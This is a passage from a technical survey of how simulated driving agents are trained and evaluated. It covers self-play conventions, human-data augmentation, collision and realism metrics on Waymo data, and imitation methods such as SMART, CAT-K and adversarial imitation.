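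The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage over self-play was statistically significant ($p = 0.01$) after Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooperating. With those games included, the difference narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$). The gap was wider in simulation, where a second model of human play replaced the person.

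The self-play agents' habits may be more informative than the scores. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually expected everyone doing a given task to walk in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference, and the agents kept walking into them until they gave way, much as in the left/right game. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap was smaller with real people because people learned to work around the agents. Two drivers who meet once at a junction have only a few seconds to learn to work around each other.

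### Adding a few observations of the existing convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed giving self-play a small sample of how the existing group behaves. In their method, observationally augmented self-play, agent $i$ maximises

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies and $\mathcal{D}_i$ is a set of recorded states and the actions agent $i$'s counterpart took in them. The first term is the usual expected reward. The second grows as the policy gives those recorded actions a higher probability, and $\lambda$, here 1, sets its weight.

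One experiment used a traffic game with ten cars on a grid. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and then received a new goal. It lost 5 points for hitting another car and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Each car observed its goal and any cars nearby. The collision penalty had to start small and rise over the first half of training, because otherwise the cars tended to learn never to move. Over 20 runs of plain self-play, the cars learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others. A car moved from a group that drove on one side to a group that drove on the other earned much less.

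Augmented self-play needed 20 observations in total, two for each car, to learn the convention of the group the new car would join. Behavioural cloning on the same observations did not produce a competent driver. Self-play taught the cars how to drive, so the observations only had to indicate which convention to use. However, the group in this test consisted of self-play agents that all followed one convention, and real drivers are less uniform.

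Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a theorem about a simpler version of the idea, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other's current policy. The observations affect only the starting policies, in which each player takes the recorded action wherever there is one. Each convention has a basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which this process ends in that convention. According to the theorem, adding observations from a convention never shrinks its basin, and at least one possible observation enlarges it.

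The theorem requires that the equilibria be pure and incompatible with one another, and that the process always settle somewhere. It also requires what Lerer and Peysakhovich call Markov strategic complements, meaning that if one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other's best response must not move away from it. The left/right game meets this condition, since the more reliably one driver keeps right, the more the other gains by doing the same. The proof covers only two players with exact best responses, so the traffic experiment, with ten neural networks learning by small steps, supports the idea separately.

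Using the observations only at the start also avoids adding equilibria that the original game doesn't have. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. The only pure equilibria are all A and all B. If the observations force one agent to choose A throughout training, the outcome in which the other four choose B also becomes stable. Gradually reducing the weight $\lambda$ to zero removes this risk in principle, although a constant weight caused no visible problems in the experiments.

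Observations can also lead to conventions that self-play almost never finds alone. In a game based on the stag hunt, two agents could collect plants worth 1 each or step on a stag together for 5 each. Stepping on it alone earned nothing. Early in training the partner rarely joins, so an agent that hunts usually earns nothing, and none of the plain self-play runs learned to hunt together. With a moderate number of observations of agents that did hunt, the agents often learned to hunt together. Zip merging may be a similar case, because a driver can count on a gap only once other drivers have learned to leave one.

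The method assumes that people are already playing some equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues doubt this because people make mistakes and do not always choose the best response. They therefore used human data only to build a training partner.

### Whether more training would be enough

Longer training has greatly improved self-play driving, even among recorded people. In log replay, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's plain policy, trained for 140 million steps, collided in 27.3% of cases, while the plain policy that Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained for 20 billion steps collided in 2.7%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different simulators and training scenes and tested different cars, but many of the earlier policy's collisions were probably due to too little training. This fits Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that training across a much wider range of situations might force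 agents to coordinate in more general ways.

After the longer training, the tested car still had at-fault collisions, in which it was moving toward a road user in front of it, in 2.1% of scenes. Policies trained directly among recorded drivers caused far fewer, so most of these collisions were avoidable. A self-play driver may behave unlike a person for at least four reasons, and more training affects them differently.

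**Arbitrary choices between equilibria.** Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that self-play gives agents no reason to prefer one side of the road. More training reinforces whichever side they choose first, and more scenes do not help if both sides work equally well in every scene. Recorded scenes break some of these ties. In WOMD, cars start in the lanes where people were driving and head for places that people reached, which probably settles which side to drive on most of the time. But these starting points and goals do not determine things like who should go first past a parked van, so the policy can still adopt a rule that people do not follow.

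Self-play can settle on conventions people do not share when the reward omits something people care about. If the reward is the same for arriving forwards and arriving in reverse, training leaves the choice to chance or to whichever is easier to learn. If people dislike something that helps the agent arrive, such as cutting in, training encourages it. The same problem occurs in the game *Overcooked*. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wanted to make tomato soup, but an agent trained to maximise the score with a varied set of partners kept adding onions, which produced worthless mixed soups. A good score may also not be what people want from a partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a Hanabi team's final score only weakly predicted how much the person liked the AI. More training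 raises the reward as written, so fixing this requires a different reward or information about people.

**Discounting rewards agents for finishing quickly.** Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues found that their plain self-play agents finished their trips in 38 steps on average, while agents trained with some human data took 64. The plain agents' positions differed from the recorded drivers' by 13.33 metres along the direction of travel but only 2.39 metres to the side, so they mostly followed human routes but drove much too fast.

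The discount factor explains why this pays. With $\gamma = 0.99$, arriving after 38 steps is worth $0.99^{38} \approx 0.68$, and arriving after 64 steps is worth about 0.53. If a crash costs 1 and ends the trip at the same moment, the fast trip remains the better choice up to a crash probability $c$ at which

$$(1 - 2c) \times 0.68 = 0.53,$$

or about 11%. The agents crash far less often than that, since among copies they can hurry without much danger, but the calculation shows how strongly the objective favours speed. A fully trained policy would hurry at least as much. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would remove the incentive, but then every arrival within the time limit would be worth the same, and the agent's pace would become another arbitrary choice.

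Copies can predict one another. In the earlier motorway merge example, a copy could avoid contact by braking gently, while a person had to brake hard or ran out of room.

More training among copies probably makes this worse. As the copies become more dependable, a smaller gap becomes safe, and taking it increases the discounted return because it saves time. Changing the training partners instead, by giving some of them slower reactions, would make small gaps unsafe again.

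## How closeness to human driving is measured

A car that never crashes can still make other drivers brake, so researchers combine several measures. They look at how often an agent reaches its destination or crashes, how severe its collisions are, how far it strays from a recorded human drive, and how well its range of behaviour covers what people did.

### Arrivals and crashes

The goal rate is the share of agents that come within two metres of their destination before time runs out, even if they hit something on the way. The collision rate is the share of episodes in which the agent touches another road user at least once, and the off-road rate is the share in which its outline crosses a road edge. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts an agent only if it arrives without colliding or going off-road.

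A policy that never moves can have a collision rate of zero (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*), so the collision rate means little without the goal rate. None of these rates measures how the agent drove between its start and its goal.

The at-fault collision rate counts a collision only if the other road user was in front of the tested car at impact and the tested car was moving toward it. This rule is meant to exclude cases in which a replayed car runs into the back of a blameless tested car.

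Ranking models by overall collision rate can give the opposite order from ranking them by at-fault collision rate. In log-replay tests by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, SMART, a traffic model trained by imitation on the whole WOMD training set, collided more often than plain self-play (4.4% against 2.7%) but was at fault less often (1.6% against 2.1%).

The at-fault rule uses only positions and directions at the moment of impact, so it can assign blame wrongly. In the motorway merge example, a person who could not brake in time would hit the policy's car from behind, so the rule would not count the policy as at fault, even though its merge caused the crash. The rule also counts a tested car as at fault if it hits a recorded car that cuts abruptly into its lane, even if no driver could have avoided the crash.

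### How hard the agent hits

A collision rate treats a tap in a car park and a crash at a junction alike. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues therefore also estimate the change in velocity at impact, which is closely related to the risk of injury. For agent $i$ hitting road user $j$, it is

$$\Delta v_i = \frac{m_j}{m_i + m_j}\,(1+e)\,(\vec v_i - \vec v_j)\cdot \hat n,$$

written here so that approaching speeds count as positive. The masses $m_i$ and $m_j$ are estimates based on each vehicle's outline, with 1,500 kg for a typical saloon car. Pedestrians count as 75 kg and cyclists as 90 kg. The unit vector $\hat n$ points from the agent's centre to the other road user's centre, and $e = 0.1$ allows for a slight rebound.

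If a saloon hits an identical stationary car at 10 m/s, its velocity changes by 0.5 × 1.1 × 10 = 5.5 m/s. If it hits a standing pedestrian at the same speed, its velocity changes by only 0.5 m/s, while the pedestrian's changes by about 10.5 m/s. The study reports the agent's velocity change, so the reported value could be very small for a crash that could kill a pedestrian.

The measure is more useful for collisions between vehicles. For the plain self-play policy, 23.3% of at-fault collisions exceeded 15 mph (6.7 m/s), the speed above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. The mean in the same table, 2.10 m/s, is harder to use because the shares above 1, 5 and 15 mph imply a mean of at least 2.5 m/s. The mean and the shares probably describe different sets of collisions.

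### Distance from the recorded path

Displacement measures compare the agent's position with that of the person who made the same trip in the recording. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two at the same moment. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also split the error into lateral and longitudinal parts. The lateral part is the distance from the agent to the nearest point on the recorded path. The longitudinal part is how far along the path that point lies ahead of or behind the person's position at that moment.

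If a person drove at 10 m/s and the agent follows the same lane at 15 m/s, then after two seconds the longitudinal error is 10 metres and the lateral error is zero. Separating the two errors showed that the plain self-play policy mostly followed human routes but drove them faster than people did, which could not be seen from its ADE of 14.07 metres alone.

A recording shows only one of the things a person might have done. If the recorded driver turned in front of an oncoming car and the agent waits for it to pass, the error is large, although many people would have waited too. Some researchers simulate several futures and score only the one closest to the recording (minADE), but a model that varies its futures widely can then look accurate by luck.

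A policy with a small error can still miss many of its goals. On the 200 training scenes of the 2024 study by Cornelisse and Vinitsky, a behavioural-cloning policy had a mean error of 0.31 metres but reached only 50% of its goals. A plain self-play policy had a mean error of 1.32 metres and reached 93%.

### Three kinds of test traffic

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues test each policy among copies of itself, in log replay and among IDM cars. The test among copies shows whether the policy has learned to drive and whether its habits are compatible when every driver shares them. Log replay tests it against recorded human driving, and the IDM test adds traffic that brakes for it.

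Comparing the first two tests gives a rough measure of how well a policy coordinates with strangers. If $c$ is the collision rate, the gap is

$$\Delta = c_{\text{log replay}} - c_{\text{self-play}}.$$

The scenes are the same in both tests and only the other drivers change, so the gap should isolate crashes that happen because the policy cannot anticipate unfamiliar drivers. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's results on 10,000 unseen scenes make it clear how to read it:

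| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions in log replay | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 14.1% | 14.4% | 0.3 |
| Plain self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 18.4 |
| Trained alone among recorded traffic | 13.2% | 19.5% | 6.3 |

The behavioural-cloning policy has almost no gap because it crashes about as often in both kinds of traffic, so a small gap is a good sign only if both crash rates are low. The policy in the last row never trained with copies of itself, so it had no private conventions to unlearn, but it still crashed more among recordings, which it had trained with, than among copies. The most likely reason is that copies sometimes brake or swerve when it makes a mistake, and recordings do not. Some of the self-play policy's 18-point gap probably has the same cause.

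In the 2026 study, which measures the gap in at-fault collisions, it was 1.5 points for plain self-play.

Log replay is an especially poor substitute for real road users when a policy drives faster than the recorded car did. The policy reaches the junction seconds earlier, and the replayed road users don't react to it. The resulting crashes penalise the policy for its speed, but they are weak evidence of whether it can tell who should go first.

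An average over all scenes mostly measures easy driving, since more than 70% of the trajectories in the 2024 study never crossed another vehicle's path. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues therefore picked the 200 scenes, out of 10,000, in which the tested car's recorded path crossed the most others. In those scenes, a plain self-play policy trained on 50,000 scenes had at-fault collisions in 4.9% of runs when the other cars replayed their recorded paths, and in 3.8% when the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controlled them.

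The lower figure for IDM is to be expected, since Montali and colleagues argue that replayed drivers seem far more aggressive than real ones, while IDM cars are too accommodating. A policy that does well in both has passed two tests that are unrealistic in opposite directions. Neither kind of traffic includes a driver who speeds up to close a gap or hesitates because the other car's intentions are unclear. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) adds learned traffic with cautious, normal and aggressive styles.

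### The realism score

The realism score ranks entries in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali and colleagues introduced in 2023 as the first public challenge for traffic agents. Each model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement. It then simulates every road user in the scene, up to 128, for eight seconds at ten steps a second, and repeats this 32 times. The model must take in the updated scene at every step. The rules also keep the automated vehicle's driver separate from the rest of the traffic, so that a developer could substitute a different driver.

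Each scene has only one recorded future, but a model can simulate as many as the evaluators want. The score therefore measures how probable the recorded future is, given the simulated ones. Whole futures are too complex to compare directly, so evaluators compare a few features, such as speed or distance to the nearest road user.

For each road user and most features, the program pools the 32 × 80 = 2,560 simulated values into a histogram. It adds 0.1 to each bar, so that none is empty, and divides by the total to get probabilities. It then looks up the probability $p(x_t)$ of the bar that contains the recorded value $x_t$ at each step, and takes the geometric mean over the $T$ steps:

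$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t)\right).$$

As an invented example, take the speed of a car approaching a junction, with ten bars that are each 2 m/s wide. The recorded driver spends 40 steps at 8–10 m/s, 20 steps at 6–8 m/s and 20 steps below 2 m/s. A model whose futures contain these speeds in the same proportions gives the three bars probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its speed likelihood is then

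$$m = \left(0.5^{40} \times 0.25^{40}\right)^{1/80} \approx 0.35.$$

A second model never slows down, so all its values fall in the 8–10 m/s bar. Each of the other bars holds only the added 0.1, which gives it a probability of about 0.00004, and the likelihood falls to about 0.006.

Even the first model, which matches the driver's speeds exactly, scores 0.35 instead of 1, because the histogram pools all the moments of the trip. Pooling also discards the order of events, so a driver who crawled first and sped up afterwards would get the same score.

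The realism score is a weighted average of the likelihoods over all features, road users and scenes. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the 2025 weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 0.05 each |
| Collision (yes or no) | 0.25 |
| Distance to the nearest road user | 0.10 |
| Time to collision at constant speed (vehicles only) | 0.10 |
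| Off-road (yes or no) | 0.25 |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 |
| Running a red light (vehicles only) | 0.05 |

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collisions and off-road events carry the most weight because people almost never cause them, which makes them clear signs of unrealistic driving.

### Scores from different years

The metric has changed several times. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) describes the winner of the 2023 challenge, which scored 0.5168. In December 2023 Waymo corrected how it calculates the collision and off-road likelihoods, and the unchanged model's score rose to 0.645. Under the corrected metric, copying the recorded future 32 times scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling.

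In 2024 Waymo smoothed its speed estimates, replaced box-shaped vehicles with rounded ones in the collision check, fixed off-road errors at overpasses and recalibrated the histograms. The 2025 version, described in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, added the red-light feature and measured time to collision only for vehicles. To compare older models, *RLFTSim* (2026) applies the 2025 weights and sets the missing red-light feature to 1, which favours the older models by up to 0.05.

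Waymo's *Challenges* lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. The leading models have almost the same published scores on the current metric. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for its own model, trained only by imitation, and 0.7857 for RLFTSim. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists 0.7855 for SMART-R1.

Self-play studies mostly use a different implementation, PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*. It keeps the challenge's logic and weights but gives each agent its recorded destination, which challenge entrants have to guess. On 10,000 scenes, recorded driving scored 0.833, a version of SMART fine-tuned in closed loop 0.795, plain self-play 0.737 and a random policy 0.497. Random and recorded driving are therefore only 0.336 apart, and plain self-play covers about 70% of that gap. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues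 report 0.755 for the same version of SMART and 0.680 for plain self-play, so even scores from the same simulator are comparable only within one study.

### High realism with frequent crashes

In that study, SMART had the highest realism score but collided in 6.1% of cases when it controlled every road user. The plain self-play policy collided in 1.0%. A policy trained with 30 minutes of human data had a realism score of 0.725 and collided in 0.2%.

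The weights explain how this can happen. When the recorded driver did not crash, the collision likelihood is roughly the share of the 32 futures without a crash. With a weight of 0.25, a collision rate of 6.1% lowers the score by about 0.015 points, only 0.013 more than a rate of 1.0%. In PufferDrive's results, SMART's advantage over self-play in the speed and acceleration features alone is about 0.036 points. A loss of 0.013 still matters among the leading models, whose scores differ by a thousandth, but better-matched speeds can easily outweigh it.

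*How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* (Cornelisse, 2025) describes several further weaknesses of the metric. One is that it measures only whether a future contains a collision. When Cornelisse added artificial collisions to recorded trajectories, one collision in each of the 32 futures cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while a collision at every step of a single future barely changed it.

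Labelling errors add to the problem. In 5,000 random training scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% an off-road event. Nearly all the collisions must be mistakes in the data, since these are ordinary drives. In Cornelisse's test, an exact copy of the recordings scored about 0.82, while a driver identical except that it never crashed or left the road scored 0.72. Cornelisse notes that 0.72 would rank 35th of 36 on the official leaderboard, though that comparison is loose because the scenes and the implementation differ.

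The experiment may overstate the penalty for safe driving, because the copy contains a collision in exactly those scenes where the labels are wrong, an advantage no real model has. Suppose a model cannot predict which 4.2% of recordings contain a false collision. If it never crashes, its average collision likelihood is 95.8%. If it crashes at random in 4.2% of its futures, the average falls to 0.958² + 0.042² ≈ 92%. A model gains by reproducing the errors only if it can predict them. Some may be predictable, for instance when the outlines of two parked cars overlap from the start. RLFTSim uses the realism score as a training reward, which gives a model a direct incentive to find such patterns.

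The score is still worth keeping because it detects faults that crash rates miss. For example, plain self-play drives unnaturally fast, and it scored worst on speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest road user. The score also rewards models for covering the range of things people do. Montali and colleagues found that 32 varied futures from one model scored 11% higher than 32 identical ones.

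Whether flawless driving should score best depends on what the agent is for. An automated vehicle should avoid every crash it can, but the simulated traffic used to test it should arguably include some distracted drivers. Montali and colleagues warn that a simulator that discards every simulated future with a collision may also hide crashes that the tested vehicle caused.

A sensible compromise is to report safety separately from the realism score. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports the score alongside collision, off-road and traffic-violation rates for every moving road user. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) accepts Cornelisse's critique and keeps the score as a secondary benchmark. Cornelisse also wants tests of when an agent acts, which gaps it accepts and whether it yields.

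### Tests with live people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky wrote in 2024 that only real-world driving can truly assess compatibility with people. They suggested having policies drive alongside people in virtual reality as a closer approximation than replay. In 2026, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues again used recordings and IDM cars in place of people, and they say it is an open question how far the results carry over to real roads. Neither study used human raters, though in both the researchers watched samples of the driving and described what they saw.

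The experiments with people in *Overcooked* and Hanabi suggest a design in which each participant meets several policies in the same situations without knowing which is which, and researchers record both the outcomes and the participant's opinion of each partner. Plain self-play and the policies trained with some human data have at-fault collision rates of roughly 2.1% and 0.7%. Distinguishing these rates at conventional statistical thresholds would take only about 1,100 encounters per policy, or under three hours of driving at nine seconds each.

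Making the encounters realistic would be harder, because people who know a crash is harmless may test the policy's limits, as some *Overcooked* players did. Participants would also learn a policy's habits, so the first few encounters would probably best indicate how strangers on a real road would cope with it.

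## Learning from recorded driving alone

Recorded drivers keep to the correct side of the road, wait their turn at a parked van and leave the gaps that other people expect. An agent that copied them perfectly would have these habits without anyone writing them into a reward. In practice the agent copies them slightly wrong, and small mistakes can carry it into situations that no recorded driver was in.

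### Recovering actions from positions

Behavioural cloning needs pairs of an observation and the action the driver took. WOMD records where each road user was, ten times a second, but not what the driver did, so researchers recover the actions by running the simulator's vehicle model backwards. In the set-up of Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, an action moves the car forward by $\Delta x$ and sideways by $\Delta y$, and turns it by $\Delta\psi$. If the car's heading is $\psi$, its position on the map changes by $p$ along the $x$-axis and $q$ along the $y$-axis:

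$$p = \Delta x\cos\psi - \Delta y\sin\psi, \qquad q = \Delta x\sin\psi + \Delta y\cos\psi.$$

The recording supplies $p$ and $q$, and solving for the action gives

$$\Delta x = p\cos\psi + q\sin\psi, \qquad \Delta y = q\cos\psi - p\sin\psi.$$
The turn $\Delta\psi$ is the difference between two successive recorded headings.

Suppose a car points 30 degrees away from the $x$-axis, and its recorded position changes by 1.0 metre along $x$ and 0.6 metres along $y$. The driver's action was then 1.17 metres forward and 2 centimetres to the left.

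The policy can choose only from a fixed set of action values, so the program rounds each recovered value to the nearest one. When the researchers replayed the rounded actions through the simulator, the cars strayed 9.7 centimetres from the recording on average, compared with 0.1 centimetres for unrounded actions. Nearly all of this error was sideways, probably because a heading error of a quarter of a degree shifts a car 4 centimetres over 10 metres. Rounding also raised the off-road rate from 0.8% to 1.2%. To keep the drift out of the training data, the researchers returned the car to its recorded position at every step before computing the observation.

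The error can be much larger. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used a bicycle model, which treats the car as one steered front wheel and one rear wheel, and rounded the actions to 21 × 31 combinations of acceleration and steering. When these actions were replayed, only 78.0% of the recording cars reached their goals and more than 12% went off the road. A policy that copies such actions accurately will also reproduce their errors.

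Both studies use training data only from the car that made the recording. That car measures its own movement well but has to estimate everyone else's from its sensors. Errors in those estimates matter because actions are calculated from small differences between successive positions. If one position is 5 centimetres too far forward, the car appears to drive 0.5 m/s too fast for a tenth of a second and 0.5 m/s too slowly for the next, which looks like braking at 10 m/s². Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained one policy on the recording cars and another on randomly chosen other vehicles. When driving recording cars, the first policy reached 73.1% of its goals and the second 48.4%. The first also did slightly better when driving other vehicles, reaching 51.0% of its goals compared with 46.2% for the second.

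Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues add that an expert was driving the recording car by hand, while the skill of the drivers around it is unknown. However, using only the recording car's driving reduces the data from a nine-second scene with ten road users from ninety seconds to nine, and leaves no examples of how pedestrians or cyclists move.

### Fitting the policy

Given a set $\mathcal{D}$ of observation–action pairs, cloning chooses the network parameters that make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

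$$\min_\theta \sum_{(o,a)\in\mathcal{D}} -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o).$$

A recorded action adds 0.69 to this sum if the policy gives it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The training uses no simulator, reward or other agents.

With continuous actions, cloning typically minimises the squared error between the predicted and recorded action, as Rahmani and colleagues note. This works badly when people do different things in the same situation. If half the drivers at a fork go left and half go right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is straight ahead, into the divider. A policy that assigns probabilities to separate actions can represent both choices.

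### How small errors grow

Cloned policies often imitate people well at each step but still crash. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained one on drone recordings of busy junctions and had it control every road user for ten seconds. Collisions involved 14.7% of the vehicles, and 10.5% left the road. The corresponding rates in the recordings were 0.16% and 0.83%, mostly because of labelling noise.

The cause is covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it drives. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it is somewhere people rarely drive, so the data contain few examples of steering back. The policy's next action is then more likely to be wrong, and the car may drift further.

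The standard bound on this effect is due to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. Suppose a drive lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In situations that human drivers reach, the policy makes a mistake with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. After its first mistake it may be outside the data, where nothing is guaranteed, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. A first mistake at step $t$ therefore costs at most $T-t+1$. If $C(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $C(\pi^*)$ the human driver's, then

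$$C(\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi^*) + \varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1) \;=\; C(\pi^*) + \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; C(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2.$$

A policy that makes one mistake per thousand steps could average about 4 bad steps in a nine-second scene of 90 steps. Doubling the scene to 180 steps raises this to about 16. If the policy could undo each mistake immediately, the averages would be 0.09 and 0.18.

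Real driving usually falls between these extremes, since most small deviations are harmless. A policy that needs at most $u$ steps to recover from a mistake has an extra cost of only about $u\varepsilon T$, which grows in proportion to the length of the drive. Developers can therefore reduce this cost by making mistakes rarer, with larger models and more data, or by teaching the policy to recover from them.

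### Predicting motion the way a language model predicts words

*SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used larger models and more data. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. SMART does the same with driving. It cuts recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and groups similar pieces to form a fixed vocabulary of short movements, such as "straight on at 30 km/h" or "slow left turn". It also cuts the map into pieces of at most 5 metres and matches them to a vocabulary of road shapes.

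A Transformer then predicts each road user's next movement token from its own past tokens, the nearby road and the neighbours' tokens. The training loss is again the negative log-probability of what the person did. To simulate traffic, the program samples a token for each road user, moves them all for half a second according to their tokens and runs the network again. Sixteen rounds cover the eight seconds of the Waymo challenge. A round takes less than 10 milliseconds on average.

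Each token covers half a second of movement rather than a tenth, so position noise matters less. A 5-centimetre error changes the average speed over half a second by only 0.1 m/s. This is probably one reason token models can learn from every road user in the scene. However, a SMART driver can't react during each half-second movement, unlike a self-play agent that acts ten times a second.

Scale helped only modestly. In tests with up to 100 million parameters and a billion motion tokens, making the network ten times larger lowered the loss by about 30%. But on the 2024 version of Waymo's realism score, the large model reached 0.7614 and a model with 7 million parameters reached 0.7591. Wu and colleagues also trained a model only on nuPlan, which covers different cities. It scored 0.7210 on Waymo's scenes, so much of what it had learned carried over to new streets.

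Diffusion models are the main alternative. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded future $x_0$ for the whole scene and trains a network to work out what it added:

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\eta, \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\eta - \eta_\theta(x_k, k, \text{scene})\big\|^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the noise level $k$ rises. To generate traffic, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps until plausible trajectories remain. It generates all the road users' trajectories together, and a developer can steer the process, for example to avoid collisions. VBD, a diffusion model of this kind, scored 0.7200 in Wu and colleagues' comparison, behind SMART. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*,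 noted that diffusion models often required a lot of computing and had trouble with long horizons.

### Practising recovery

SMART's developers replaced some tokens in the training data with slightly wrong ones to teach the model to recover from mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that this did not improve the realism score on Waymo's data, probably because the random deviations did not resemble the model's own mistakes. It would be better to let the model drive and teach it to recover from wherever it ends up.

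Steering back towards the recording may not make sense. If the recorded driver turned left at a junction and the model goes straight on, the model would have to swerve across the junction to return. Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of training with actions drawn at random from the model's five most probable tokens, and realism fell from 0.758 to 0.648.

Their solution, Closest Among Top-K (CAT-K), keeps the model near the recording while still using actions it might choose:

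1. Train the model by ordinary cloning.
2. Start a recorded scene. For each road user, list the $K$ most probable tokens according to the model.
3. Move the road user along whichever of these ends closest to the person's recorded next position.
4. From the same starting point, search the whole vocabulary for the token that ends closest to that recorded position. This is the correct answer for the step.
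5. Repeat to the end of the scene, then adjust the network to make the correct answers more probable.

If $s_t$ is the road user's current state, $\hat s_{t+1}$ the recorded next state, $f(s_t, c)$ the state that token $c$ leads to and $d$ a distance, the two choices are

$$c_t = \arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top-}K} d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big), \qquad \hat c_t = \arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{vocabulary}} d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big).$$

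The first choice decides where the road user goes, and the second is the training target. They differ only when the best token is not among the model's $K$ most probable. The road user then drifts a little, and the next target trains the model to correct that drift. With $K=1$ the road user always follows the model's most probable token, and with $K$ equal to the whole vocabulary the method is ordinary cloning. Zhang and colleagues used $K=32$ with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and values from 16 to 64 worked about equally well.

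CAT-K raised the 7-million-parameter SMART's score on the 2024 leaderboard from 0.7591 to 0.7702, ahead of the model 14 times its size. Some of the gain came from a better vocabulary and tuning. Plain cloning reached 0.7671 after an extensive search for better settings, so CAT-K itself added about 0.003. In a separate test where the model drove only the automated vehicle, its collision rate fell from 5.7% to 4.2%.

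The method depends on a good starting model, because the human's choice has to be among the $K$ most probable tokens. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues applied it to small SMART models trained on little data. With 30 minutes of driving, it raised the collision rate in log replay from 17.9% to 23.3%. With the full Waymo dataset, it lowered the at-fault collision rate on the most interactive scenes from 4.5% to 2.7%.

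### Learning a reward from the recordings

Adversarial imitation also lets the policy drive in closed loop, but it replaces the recorded answers with a learned reward. A second network, the discriminator, sees observation–action pairs from both the recordings and the simulation and estimates the probability $D(o,a)$ that a pair is real. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, in Konstantinidis and colleagues' version by self-play with PPO, on the reward

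$$\tilde r(o,a) = \log D(o,a) - \log\big(1-D(o,a)\big).$$

An action that the discriminator rates 90% likely to be human gets a reward of 2.2, and one rated 10% likely gets −2.2. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences, which the policy then learns to reduce.

This reward can encourage agents to crash if a crash ends their drive. A perfect discriminator outputs $D = p_{\text{real}}/(p_{\text{real}}+p_{\text{sim}})$, where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{sim}}$ are the frequencies of the pair in the recordings and in the simulation. The reward is then $\log(p_{\text{real}}/p_{\text{sim}})$. Its average over simulated driving is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, so it is negative until they match exactly, and an agent can avoid further penalties by crashing early.

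Earlier work added a constant of 5 to every reward to make staying on the road worthwhile. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the constant during training so that the average reward stays at a chosen target. Their policy had a collision rate of 0.38%, compared with 14.7% for the same network trained by cloning, and ended slightly closer to the recorded positions. Training it took about 44 hours on one graphics processor, while cloning took three hours.

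Raising the target made the agents crash less, but beyond a certain point it also made them drive less like the recorded people. The best target was 9 on one dataset and 33 on the other, so the designer still has to choose this number when using adversarial imitation. Zhang and colleagues add that training can be unstable and that the policy may collapse onto a few kinds of behaviour.

### Adding a reward for safety or realism

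Cloning treats a crash as just another unlikely action, and a reward can make it explicitly bad. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained an automated car's policy on both signals at once:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

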